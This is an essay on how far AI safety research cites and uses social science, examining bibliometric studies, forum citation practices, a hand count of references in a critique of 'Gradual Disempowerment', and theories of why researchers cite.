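In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) asked how researchers decide what behaviour is socially desirable. They began with 37,260 papers published between 2022 and August 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the NLP archive. They kept the 1,089 that matched at least two of seven keywords, which included "alignment", "moral" and "preferences". They then removed clusters on unrelated topics, such as medical applications, which left 790 papers.

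Three master's students in computational linguistics read the titles and abstracts of all 790 papers. They first practised on 100 papers in two rounds. Their agreement (average kappa) rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on whether a paper was about alignment, and from 0.57 to 0.73 on whether it had a social side. They then divided up the rest and worked alone. They judged 497 papers to be about alignment, 291 of which dealt with its social side. Excluding ten that went beyond text left 281.

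The students also labelled the goal each paper set for a system, such as being safe or adapting to its user. The most common label was "underspecified", which they gave to 69 papers (25%). Dönmez and Falenska report no agreement figure for these labels. The students saw only titles and abstracts, so some of the 69 papers may specify the goal in the main text.

Dönmez and Falenska then read every paper in the clusters on values, morals and culture, and a selection of the others. They counted a design choice as theoretically justified if its authors linked it to a named framework, a social-scientific concept or a reasoned argument about the behaviour or population in question. They conclude that researchers rarely justify their choices in this way, often leave the norms behind them unspecified, and frequently fail to define whose judgements they have in mind. They give no percentages for any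 of this, but they do name the papers they consider well or poorly grounded in their discussion of values, morals and culture, so we can count them:

| Subject | Grounded in a well-known framework | Loosely defined |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 7 | 14 |
| Morals | 11 | 10 |
| Culture | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 34 |

Another eight papers fall in between because they point to a framework but adapt the concept to their own method. Of the 66 papers, 36% have a clear theoretical basis and 52% do not. "Rarely" is too strong for this group, but it may better suit the 75 papers on optimising systems for people's preferences. Dönmez and Falenska write that these papers typically capture values and norms only indirectly, through ratings, but give no comparable list for them.

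The selection probably overstates how much alignment research as a whole engages with social theory, since it leaves out 206 papers that the students judged purely technical. The selected papers are also all from NLP, and many of their authors may have no connection with the AI safety community. Loose definitions may simply be common in NLP. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 NLP papers on morality and found that most neither define their terms clearly nor follow definitions from philosophy.

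Dönmez and Falenska disagree with Smart and colleagues about what counts as a good use of social science. Dönmez and Falenska recommend, among other frameworks, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which proposes a fixed set of values found in all cultures. Smart and colleagues consider this theory too individualistic and say that ethnographic research challenges it. If a team measured a chatbot's values with Schwartz's categories, Dönmez and Falenska would probably call the work theoretically grounded, whereas Smart and colleagues might call its conception of values too narrow. Critics who say that safety researchers ignore social science may therefore be objecting to which social science they use.

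### The word "ethics" at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, studied vocabulary rather than theory. They searched what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025 for "ethics", "ethical" and related words, and found them in 16 of 424 web articles (3.8%) and 31 of 180 publications (17.2%). Of the 30 publications they analysed further, 24 use such words three times or fewer. The three highest counts were 12 in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 11 in Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, and 9 in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI wrote the first and last with outside partners, and Wilfley and colleagues suggest that such partners encourage more explicit discussion of ethics.

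Wilfley and colleagues counted words rather than citations, and they excluded reference lists from the text they analysed. At least two researchers reviewed unclear cases, but the study reports no measure of agreement.

Word counts can overstate or understate engagement with ethics. A count of "ethics" includes a paper that uses a dataset called ETHICS and an announcement that OpenAI's new compliance officer used to be "Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer" at Uber, but it would miss a paper about racial bias that never uses the word. Wilfley and colleagues noticed the same problem with "policy", which appeared 143 times in the 2017 web articles, mostly because a policy in reinforcement learning is a rule for choosing actions.

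Their most striking comparison is between 687 uses of "safe" or "safety" in the 2024 web articles and seven of "ethics". The two figures may not be comparable, because the second may count articles rather than uses. The yearly counts for "ethics" add up to 16, which is also the number of articles that contain such words, even though five of those articles use them more than once. No article uses them more than three times, so if the seven is a count of articles, there could be up to 17 uses in 2024, with three in each of those five articles and one in each of the other two. "Safe" and "safety" would still be about 40 times as common.

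Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to improve its reputation without accepting any real constraint. The charge is odd because OpenAI hardly uses the word "ethics". They could reply that OpenAI now uses "safety" and "responsible" for the same purpose, but they would have to compare its words with its conduct to show this. They also studied only one company, so it is unclear whether 17.2% is low for an AI laboratory.

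### Why researchers avoid studying people

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research that collects data from people, for instance through experiments, interviews or fieldwork. Interviewees valued this research because automated tests often fail to capture what harm means in practice, and because governments need evidence of how AI affects people.

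The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time at 2.6 on average and lack of funding at 2.3, compared with 1.2 for doubts about the usefulness or robustness of such studies. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had needed $300,000 for a study of people working with AI.

Training and status matter too. Not knowing how to run such studies affected technical researchers (1.9) more than sociotechnical researchers (0.9), a group that includes psychologists and STS scholars. Some interviewees had supervisors who opposed research on people. One woman in a theoretical group avoided it because she feared colleagues would dismiss it as "'woman' research".

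Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate the usefulness of different methods for studying four risks and fitted a statistical model to the ratings. For serious risks that already exist, the model implies that both groups rated studies of people as more useful than other methods, sociotechnical researchers by 0.74 points and technical researchers by 0.42. For serious future risks, which the survey represented with human extinction, the differences were 0.41 and 0.09. Technical researchers therefore saw almost no difference between the two kinds of method for the risk most closely associated with AI safety.

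The sample probably makes the field look more receptive to such research than it is. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference on safe and ethical AI, and only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry. The interviewees volunteered, so they were probably already interested in the subject. Three of the team coded the interviews and the whole team agreed on the themes, but they did not report a measure of agreement.

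Lack of time and money can explain why a safety researcher doesn't run an experiment on people, but it is a weaker excuse for not citing one, because reading a published study takes little of either. Unfamiliarity with the methods and their low prestige are more likely to affect both what researchers read and what they do.

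## Forum posts and preprints, which most studies leave out

Critics who call AI safety insular often have its online forums in mind, but the studies described so far mostly analysed papers, and Roytburg and Miller left out even preprints. A lot of AI safety research appears first or only in the grey literature (work published outside journals and conference proceedings), which includes forum posts, blog posts and laboratory reports. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of what the forum posts cite.

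### Why citation databases miss forum posts

LessWrong is a discussion site for rationality, AI and related subjects, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective offshoot for alignment research. Posts there usually link to other works in the text instead of listing them at the end. Citation databases find citations by matching entries in reference lists to records of other works, so they miss the citations in a typical post. They often have no record of the post either, so they also miss citations to it.

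Google Scholar indexes ordinary web pages and could create such records. In November 2022, however, *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* noted that the search engine was showing posts from the related EA Forum under the wrong titles. A commenter found only about 48 links from the whole site. The pages lacked the hidden tags that Google Scholar uses to identify a work's title, author and date. In a comment on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* (2023), the blogger Gwern said he had got his own site indexed by adding a few of these tags. The tags make a post easier to find and cite, but they don't record what the post cites.

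Identifying authors is also difficult. In *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, Yalvacer asked for a citation tool on the two forums, and someone pointed out in reply that a post's author is sometimes identified only by a username. One of the most prolific writers on alignment theory up to 2022 used the pseudonym "Diffractor".

Even researchers who study this literature make mistakes when citing it. Roytburg and Miller's reference list gives "Alignment Forum" as the author of a 2022 post, so a database would credit the website. A 2022 analysis of alignment research by Jan Kirchner and colleagues dates the announcement of the Alignment Forum to 2022, but EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates it to 10 July 2018. Kirchner and colleagues probably recorded the year they looked up the page. Anyone who used such records to work out who had an idea first could be wrong by years.

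Some authors turn their posts into preprints, which databases do cover, but this can take a lot of work. David Manheim and a co-author spent roughly 150 hours converting a post that had taken less than 20 hours to write, partly because they added figures and citations. The same argument can therefore have a full reference list as a preprint and none as a post. arXiv also rejects some posts. It twice rejected Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking (when a neural network suddenly learns to generalise long after memorising its training data), the second time after he had reformatted it as a paper.

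### A map of the field in 2022

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) tried to bring together the scattered literature. By March 2022 they had collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, 28,259 LessWrong posts (28,252 in their table) and 707 alignment papers from arXiv, along with blogs, books, wikis and interview transcripts. They used the LessWrong posts only as a baseline, and their main analysis covered the Alignment Forum and arXiv. In that analysis, forum posts outnumbered papers by about three to one, though many posts are much shorter than a paper.

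To group the texts by subject, Kirchner and colleagues converted each title and abstract into numbers with SPECTER, a program similar to SentenceBERT. For forum posts, which often have no abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs. They applied k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of points (five here), assigns every text to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To name each group, they looked at who had written the most in it.

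| Group | Texts | Where most of this research tends to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations (theory) | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment (human preferences) | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment (systems that take actions) | 567 | arXiv |
| AI governance (politics, economics, ethics) | 383 | Alignment Forum |

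The groups add up to 3,201 texts, but the two sources together contain only 2,845, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain the difference in the paper. They acknowledge that their choice of five groups was partly subjective.

In 2022, research on governance and human values tended to appear on the forum (last column). These are the subjects where one would most expect safety researchers to use social science, so a study restricted to papers would have left out much of the writing most relevant to the complaint. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Posts on governance may cite more social science than technical papers do, or they may cite less because no reviewer asks for it.

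Kirchner and colleagues collected 1,679 arXiv papers cited by the 707 alignment papers to train a classifier to tell alignment research from related AI research. They did not count links or references in the forum posts. Their list of cited papers leaves out books and most social science because it includes only papers on arXiv. Citations also indirectly influenced the map, since SPECTER's developers trained it on citations between scientific papers, but the map does not show what any particular post cites.

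The data are now old. They predate ChatGPT, and the field has grown enormously since.

### Why a later study rejected citation analysis

In 2026, social science doctoral students mapped co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers. They seriously considered analysing citations too, but decided against it because they found no convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints. They also thought citations were much more ambiguous than co-authorship, and they were more interested in collaboration than in influence.

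Older papers have had longer to collect citations, which makes it hard to compare papers by how often others cite them. Age hardly affects a count of what safety papers themselves cite, because a reference list is complete when the paper appears. The students' reasons are therefore good reasons for leaving citations out of a study of influence, but they don't rule out a test of the citation claim.

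The students chose the 200 papers by hand to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started with landmark papers, then followed social media, the forums and Google Scholar, and checked the result against four reading lists, including LessWrong's selection of its best posts on AI safety. The papers have 1,815 authors, more than 95% of whom belong to a single connected network.

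They concluded that a small group of people with several affiliations keeps the network connected. These people are less than 10% of the authors but more than 60% of those in the top quarter for betweenness, a measure of how many shortest paths between other authors run through a person. The percentages don't quite fit, because 60% of a quarter is 15% of all authors. Most authors probably score zero, which would leave far fewer than a quarter above the cut-off. If someone has only one paper in the collection, their co-authors are all linked to each other, so no shortest path needs to go through that person. Having several affiliations across papers also seems to require at least two papers, so part of the result follows from the definitions.

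The students posted their results on LessWrong and asked readers to check the sample. One reader thought 200 papers were too few and suggested adding work from fellowship programmes such as MATS, which alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader also suspected that universities look central partly because these programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Another recommended a citation network and noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone. The students agreed that a larger and less selective sample would be an important check. They had avoided choosing papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of a fragmented field.

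This exchange was a kind of quick peer review by LessWrong readers, who are more likely to notice a missing safety paper than a missing sociology paper.

### How ideas spread without references

The four channels mentioned earlier, from forums to prize competitions, come from a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, the study argues that groups interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the far future and existential risk have merged into one community, held together by building up its membership and producing knowledge. In the study's opening example, a student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and then reads safety papers posted on the forums. By then the student has absorbed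 many ideas that a later paper might use without citing.

In an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that researchers, out of a sense of urgency, post work on forums without peer review and build on each other's posts very quickly. Most people she and her colleagues came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, philosophy or physics. Their shared reading included *Superintelligence*, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, all by philosophers.

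Forecasts and prizes can also spread ideas. Ajeya Cotra's long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive circulated on LessWrong, and Kirchner and colleagues cite it from there. A prize competition gets people to write about a question its organisers have chosen and gives entrants a reason to learn how the organisers think about it.

The study describes a culture but doesn't measure how often ideas travel by any of these routes. It also deliberately omits a close look at parallel communities such as AI ethics, so it can't show that AI safety depends more on informal channels than those communities do.

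### Speed and isolation

The main defence of informal publishing is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time when new models appear so often. Forum posts are also free to read, and the discussion below them can be more detailed than anything in a journal. Conference reviewing also has problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT.

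*An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 plan for a peer-reviewed journal, adds to the case for forums by arguing that traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature and that machine learning conferences put too much weight on short-term capabilities. It also criticises the forums because only the most popular work tends to get deep expert review. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* rejects comments and upvotes as a substitute for peer review. It argues that many communities have looked for the best way to establish the truth together, and nearly every discipline settled on peer review. That argument is weaker in machine learning, where researchers of all kinds now rely on preprints.

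Isolation is the more serious worry. Transformer reports that when David Krueger, a machine learning professor, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in academic venues, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." The Alignment Forum also restricts membership to people who have earned the trust of existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. Even a job in alignment isn't enough. A sociologist who spotted a rediscovered idea would find it easier to comment on LessWrong than to join the forum where researchers discuss alignment among themselves.

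Peer review alone wouldn't solve this. Most NLP papers are peer reviewed, yet sociology receives only 1% of their citations, probably because the reviewers are NLP researchers too. The planned journal intends to recruit some reviewers from neighbouring disciplines and to publish a reviewer's summary of how each paper relates to earlier work. If it does, someone from outside the field might ask about a missing reference before publication.

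There is little data on how well alignment research is checked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie calls this a pilot for a "bibliometric baseline", but he recorded whether each paper followed five research practices and did not analyse what the papers cite. He was the only coder, and zero out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%. A paper also can't cite later replications of its own work, so this measure tends to give low figures.

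### How to count what forum posts cite

Data for a citation count are available. *lesswrong 260509*, a dataset from 2026, contains 45,933 LessWrong posts and 906,338 comments on every subject the site covers. The *AI Alignment Research Dataset* has 14,271 documents and includes a field for a bibliography, though the field would be empty for a post without a reference list.

A researcher would first select the posts about AI safety and extract the links from each page's code, because plain text keeps the words "this paper" but drops the address behind them. The researcher would then identify the work each link refers to. One paper may have an arXiv page, a PDF, a journal page and a copy on its author's website, and a link to a news story may be meant as a reference to the study it reports. Some links will be dead, and the researcher would have to look for archived copies.

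Posts also name authors and books without linking to them. A language model could find most of these mentions, but someone has to decide which ones count as citations. For example, "Goodhart's law", the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Safety researchers often use the term, usually without meaning to cite anything he wrote.

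The researcher also has to remove duplicates, since a post may link to the same paper five times, and the same text may appear on a blog, on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum. Finally, the researcher assigns each work to a field, which involves the same difficulties in drawing borders between fields as in studies of papers.

To see how much these decisions matter, suppose a set of posts contains 1,000 links, 10 of which lead to works of social science.

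| After this step | Items counted | Social science | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract all links | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% |
| Remove links to images, profiles and tools | 800 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Count each work once per post | 600 | 8 | 1.3% |
| Add 60 works named without a link, 20 of them social science | 660 | 28 | 4.2% |
| Leave out 360 links to other forum posts | 300 | 28 | 9.3% |

The largest changes come from the last two rows. Works without a link probably include many books, because books often have no free copy to link to, and scholars in STS and the social sciences write a lot of them. Counting only links would therefore tend to understate how much social science the posts use. Links to other forum posts belong in a measure of how inward-looking the forums are, but including them obscures which outside work safety researchers choose to cite.

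Kirchner and colleagues' entire collection came to 89 million tokens, which would cost about $9 to process with GPT-6 Luna at the price given earlier. People would still have to check the model's results. If 5% of posts cited social science, reading a random sample of 450 by hand would estimate that share to within about two percentage points.

### What a link count misses in one post

The doctoral students' LessWrong post about their 200 papers links to a feedback form, the full list of papers and larger versions of two diagrams. A program that extracts links would count the form and the diagrams as references, and would count the list as one reference instead of 200.

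The students also mention "Newman's weighting" in the post, a way of reducing the influence of papers with many authors. A search for names would pick up Mark Newman, a physicist who studies networks, but wouldn't show which of his papers the students meant. They divide by the square root of the number of co-authors, whereas Newman usually divides by the number itself.

The students write that AI safety looks less like a unified field than a "trading zone", where institutions exchange knowledge, money and legitimacy while keeping their independence. The phrase comes from the historian of science Peter Galison, who used it to explain how physicists from different traditions work together. The post never names him, so unless the phrase itself is linked, counting links or searching for names would miss this borrowing from STS. Only a reader who already knew Galison's work would notice it. The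 students are social scientists writing about the structure of a research field, so they very probably know where the phrase comes from.

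## The references in a critique of "Gradual Disempowerment", counted by hand

Sorting references by discipline takes dozens of small decisions, which are easier to see in one paper than in a database of thousands. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes large claims about society, and critics have said that it uses social science poorly. The hand count below covers the works that one of these critics, Jedlička, cites in his critique. It therefore doesn't measure how much social science Kulveit and colleagues cite, and a single paper is an illustration too small to represent the field.

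### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. People influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems need them. For example, a government that depends on workers' taxes and soldiers' obedience has a reason to keep both groups reasonably content, and that reason weakens if AI can do their jobs. Losing influence in one area then leads to losing it in others, since economic power shapes culture and politics. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible and might even end in human extinction. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent it. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, one of them summarizes the argument by saying that social systems serve people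 mostly because people are useful to them.

### What critics say is missing

Jedlička says "Gradual Disempowerment" relies on a systems approach to social theory, which treats society as a set of interacting parts. He accepts this approach as legitimate but thinks it handles conflict and deliberate action badly. He would add theories of social conflict, research on how grievances turn into organised movements, and comparisons of institutions. The European Union's labour protections, he argues, may absorb job losses better than American institutions would, so disempowerment need not happen everywhere at once.

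His historical evidence for resistance includes the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. But he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. He also reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces enhanced by AI to hold off a revolution, so they do briefly consider conflict. The failed revolts support their expectation at least as well as they support his. His point about differing institutions is stronger, because it challenges their claim that the loss of influence would be global. Kulveit and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to his critique, which came out in August 2026.

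In an earlier exchange in the LessWrong comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader credited the paper with some discussion of rentier states but wanted more of that kind. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue, so it depends less on taxing its citizens. The reader recommended another forum post for its concrete scenarios and its comparisons with present-day coordination failures. One of the authors agreed with much of the comment and said the paper should have explained more about how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover.

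Political scientists have a great deal to offer on this subject, but a reference count would capture very little of it. In a review of the "political resource curse", the claim that natural resource wealth tends to harm a country's government, Ross (2015) writes that hundreds of studies have appeared since 2001. He finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer, though other researchers have questioned whether oil is the cause. Someone who cited Ross's review would add one political science reference to the count, and so would someone who cited a book from the 1980s and had read nothing since.

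In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, an economist asked when humans were ever in control and credited fellow economist Robin Hanson with having seen this problem a few years earlier. The post's main objection is that the paper gives no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. A lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, the economist argues, yet societies rarely unite to exploit one person. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't seem to need collusion, however, because each company or government could stop relying on people for its own reasons.

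### Sorting 86 works

Counting footnotes, Jedlička cites 86 different works in his introduction and in his discussions of history, interpretation, political mobilisation and institutions. The count leaves out his later discussion of social psychology, so it understates his use of psychology.

The basic rule is to classify a work by its subject:

- If a recent work is little known, the point that Jedlička cites it for decides its class.
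- Research on AI models and documents from AI companies go under AI safety and machine learning.
- News stories, interviews, speeches, laws, opinion polls and official reports go under "other". So does psychology, because the scheme has no class for it.

An alternative rule reclassifies a work by its first author's discipline, but only if that author is best known as a philosopher, an economist or a political scientist.

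| Class | By subject | Share | By author | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 5 | 5.8% | 6 | 7.0% |
| Political science and history | 11 | 12.8% | 14 | 16.3% |
| Sociology, anthropology and STS | 20 | 23.3% | 16 | 18.6% |
| Philosophy | 2 | 2.3% | 6 | 7.0% |
| AI ethics | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| AI safety and machine learning | 21 | 24.4% | 17 | 19.8% |
| Other | 27 | 31.4% | 27 | 31.4% |
| Total | 86 | 100% | 86 | 100% |

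The economics class includes Oliver Williamson's 1985 book on economic institutions. The political science and history class includes Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé's book on the Swing Riots. Works by Max Weber and Robert Merton are in sociology. One of the two philosophy works is by Heinrich Rickert, who in 1902 contrasted the search for general laws with the study of unique events. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is in AI safety. "Other" includes Eisenhower's 1961 speech on the military-industrial complex and the European Union's AI law.

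Several of these works could have been classified differently. *Capital* is counted under economics and the *Communist Manifesto* under political science. But Marx trained as a philosopher, and Jedlička discusses him as a theorist of class conflict, which would suit sociology. Weber held chairs in economics, so his work could have been counted there.

Economics, political science, history, sociology, anthropology and STS account for 36 of the 86 works, or 42%. Adding the seven works on psychology and on how people perceive AI would raise that to 43, or half. Without those seven, excluding the works classed as "other" from the total gives 36 of 59, or 61%.

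None of the 86 works clearly belongs to AI ethics, even though "Gradual Disempowerment" is about AI's effects on society. A paper can therefore draw heavily on social science and still neglect AI ethics, so a study that counts the two together could miss that a paper neglects one of them.

### When the author's discipline decides

Nine works change class under the author rule. Four move from AI safety to philosophy because Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Joseph Carlsmith and Atoosa Kasirzadeh are philosophers. Four move from sociology to political science, including books by Langdon Winner and Sidney Tarrow. The ninth, a history of railway gauges, moves to economics because its author, Douglas Puffert, is an economic historian trained as an economist.

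The count for philosophy rises from two works to six, while the combined total for the social sciences and history stays at 36. That total doesn't change because the works no longer counted as sociology or history are counted under a neighbouring social science instead. A claim about how much philosophy or sociology a paper cites should state the classification rule next to the number.

Allan Dafoe's 2015 article *On Technological Determinism* shows why the choice of classification rule matters for the accusation against AI safety. The article deals with a central topic of STS and appeared in an STS journal, but Dafoe is a political scientist who went on to found the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the organisations whose papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included in their safety corpus. A safety researcher's citation of it could be evidence of reading STS or of reading a colleague. The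 article counts as STS under the subject rule, as political science under the author rule, and as AI safety under a rule that classifies authors by the community they work in.

Large studies usually classify references by journal because looking up thousands of authors is impractical. Abramo, D'Angelo and Zhang (2018), in *A comparison of two approaches for measuring interdisciplinary research output*, did this for 43,667 publications by Italian academics. They compared the spread of subjects in each reference list with the fields of the publication's authors. Italian professors must register in one of 370 fields, which makes the comparison unusually precise. References generally covered more fields when the authors came from more fields, though some individual papers were noticeable exceptions.

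Jedlička's paper would be one of the exceptions. He is its only author and works at an institute of philosophy. By Abramo and colleagues' convention, a paper with one author can't be interdisciplinary, yet most of his scholarly references are to other fields. Their journal method would also miss much of his list, including news stories, speeches and laws, because it counts only references indexed in the Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. Leaving these out would probably raise the social sciences' share of the references counted.

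The count can also depend on which version of the paper is used, because references can change between versions. Kulveit and colleagues published "Gradual Disempowerment" as a preprint and later as an 11-page conference paper. Between the two, they changed "human interests" to "human preferences" in one sentence of the abstract.

### References that carry the argument

The next step is to ask whether Jedlička could remove a work, along with the idea he takes from it, and still make the same argument. Of the 20 works in sociology, anthropology and STS, about seven seem essential:

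- Dafoe and Winner supply the idea of technological determinism, which he accuses the scenarios of.
- Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg supply the notion of a social mechanism, which organises his critique.
- C. Wright Mills and Ralf Dahrendorf support his objection that a systems approach neglects conflict.
- William and Dorothy Thomas, and Merton, supply the idea that people act on a situation as they perceive it, so that a false belief can come true. In Merton's example, customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail.

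The last idea matters most because Jedlička's main proposal depends on people acting on what they believe is coming. Jedlička proposes that the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before such AI arrives.

Most of the other 13 support a sentence or fill out a list. Weber, for example, appears only in a sentence that names several traditions concerned with how people interpret the world. Another reader might classify a few works differently, but it would be hard to argue that all 20 are equally important to the paper. Marx falls outside this class. *Capital* is counted under economics, but Jedlička uses none of its economics and cites Marx mainly to show that a social theory can inspire the movements it describes.

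Fourteen of the 20 references date from 2006 or earlier, and the 1978 edition of Weber translates a work first published in the 1920s. Citing these works isn't evidence of familiarity with current sociology, though old theories can still be right.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a shorter example, makes more use of its references. It relates a mathematical model of how people lose control to five classic accounts of power and freedom. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl measured one person's power over another by how much the first can change what the second does. The model uses the second person's behaviour without that influence as a baseline and expresses the size of the change as a number, ε. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's account of power as keeping options from being considered corresponds to a decline in what a person can guarantee. Steven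 Lukes's account, in which the powerful shape what people want, has no counterpart in the model because the paper leaves changes in people's wants for future work.

All five references would do better on the removal test than most of Jedlička's, since each matches a part of the model or marks something outside it. But a count by discipline would weight them the same as any five names in a list. Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes would go under political science, Philip Pettit's book on republican freedom under philosophy, and Amartya Sen's work on human capabilities under economics or philosophy.

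## What a missing citation can show about intellectual debt

Researchers fall well short of citing every work they owe something to, so a missing citation does not prove that there was no debt. The information scientist Manfred Kochen described the ideal of complete citation in 1987, and Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* reviews several decades of argument about why papers don't meet it.

### Why researchers cite

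References help readers check claims, but the sociologist Robert Merton thought they also served a moral purpose by acknowledging intellectual debts. Scientists give their results away by publishing them, and in return the people who use those results credit the source. Merton believed that researchers learn this norm in training and that peer review helps enforce it.

If so, researchers should rarely leave out an important source. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole wrote in 1972 that such omissions are seldom malicious and more often due to oversight or lack of awareness. They assumed that omissions of less influential work were random. Critics accuse AI safety researchers of repeatedly leaving out the same few fields, which would contradict that assumption.

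Nigel Gilbert argued in 1977 that authors cite to persuade. They choose papers that their intended readers regard as important and correct, and may cite a respected paper that has little to do with their own. If he is right, a reference list depends on the paper's audience as well as its sources. A safety researcher who took an idea from a sociologist might not cite the sociologist because the name would not help persuade other safety researchers.

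Several studies count against the cruder version of this theory, in which authors mostly cite big names. Harriet Zuckerman pointed out that only 6.3% of 10.6 million citations from the late 1970s went to works cited at least ten times in five years. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, with a slight preference for the less famous. Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield found that papers with shorter reference lists gave a smaller share of them to authoritative works, which suggests that authors don't favor such works when they have to be selective.

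But these studies measured standing across whole disciplines, and a small community has its own authorities. A LessWrong post can be a standard reference for alignment researchers but unknown to everyone else. Gilbert's milder point, that authors write for a particular audience, still holds.

Asking authors why they cite what they do helps only a little. Terrence Brooks asked 26 researchers about 900 of their references and found that persuasion was the most common motive and giving credit the least important. White cautions that the researchers probably took "persuasion" to mean building a case, which is honest. Nicolaisen objects that people are often only partly aware of why they cited one work rather than another. They would find it even harder to explain why they didn't cite a work that never came to mind.

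### How much influence goes uncited

In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts tested the assumption that scientists cite their influences. They read 15 papers on the history of genetics, a subject they knew, and identified the earlier work each paper had drawn on. As Nicolaisen reports, the papers needed at least 719 references to cover these influences but contained only 216, or 30%. The best paper covered 64% of its influences, and the worst had no references.

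The MacRobertses later said that 30% was typical of the other fields they knew, including sociology and psychology. But the original sample was small, and the result depends on how well they recognised influences. If they mistook some resemblances for influences, the true share of influences cited was higher.

Taken at face value, the 30% makes a single missing citation very weak evidence about use. Suppose you think it equally likely that a safety paper did or didn't draw on a certain sociology book, and that its authors would cite the book only if they had drawn on it. If authors cite 30% of their influences, the probability that they used the book, given that they don't cite it, is

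(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 41%

The missing citation lowers the probability from 50% to 41%. A citation missing from many papers is much stronger evidence. If ten papers had all drawn on the book and each had an independent 30% chance of citing it, there would be about a 3% chance that none of them cited it.

Defenders of citation analysis rely on this kind of reasoning. They accept that individual reference lists are incomplete but argue that large collections still show the pattern of influence. That works only if authors omit works from every field at similar rates. Suppose a set of papers has 1,000 influences, 100 of them from social science:

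| How authors cite | Technical references | Social science references | Social science share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of both kinds | 270 | 30 | 10% |
| 32% of technical influences, 12% of social science | 288 | 12 | 4% |

Both rows have 300 references and the same influences. Someone counting references in the second row would conclude that social science supplied 4% of the influences, when it supplied 10%. Adding more papers would not correct the error. A low share of references to social science is therefore compatible with two of the critics' claims: that safety researchers seldom use it, and that they use it without saying so.

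To trace influence, the MacRobertses advised watching scientists at work, reading their notebooks and noting what the scientists read. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2018) later complained in *The mismeasure of science* that most people had brushed aside their criticisms of citation counts. They objected to using citations to evaluate research, but the same gaps in citations affect any attempt to trace ideas through them.

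### Citing without reading

A citation doesn't prove that the author read the work, either. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 94 researchers in areas such as machine learning and computer security and found that 41.5% had at some time pasted a reference from the internet without checking its contents. The figure concerns bibliographic details such as titles and dates, which someone can fail to check even after reading the paper closely, so it doesn't measure how many researchers cited work they hadn't read.

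Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools for research, 13 (17.3%) said they had cited a paper suggested by AI without reading its full text. And 38 of 84 respondents (45%) said they would cite a paper based on its abstract or title if they couldn't get the full text. Both figures are self-reported, so the real rates may be higher.

Researchers can copy an error in a citation even when they have read the work they cite. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cited the same work under the same wrong title. The "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers, supplies that wrong title, so the 16 teams may have read the work and then clicked the button.

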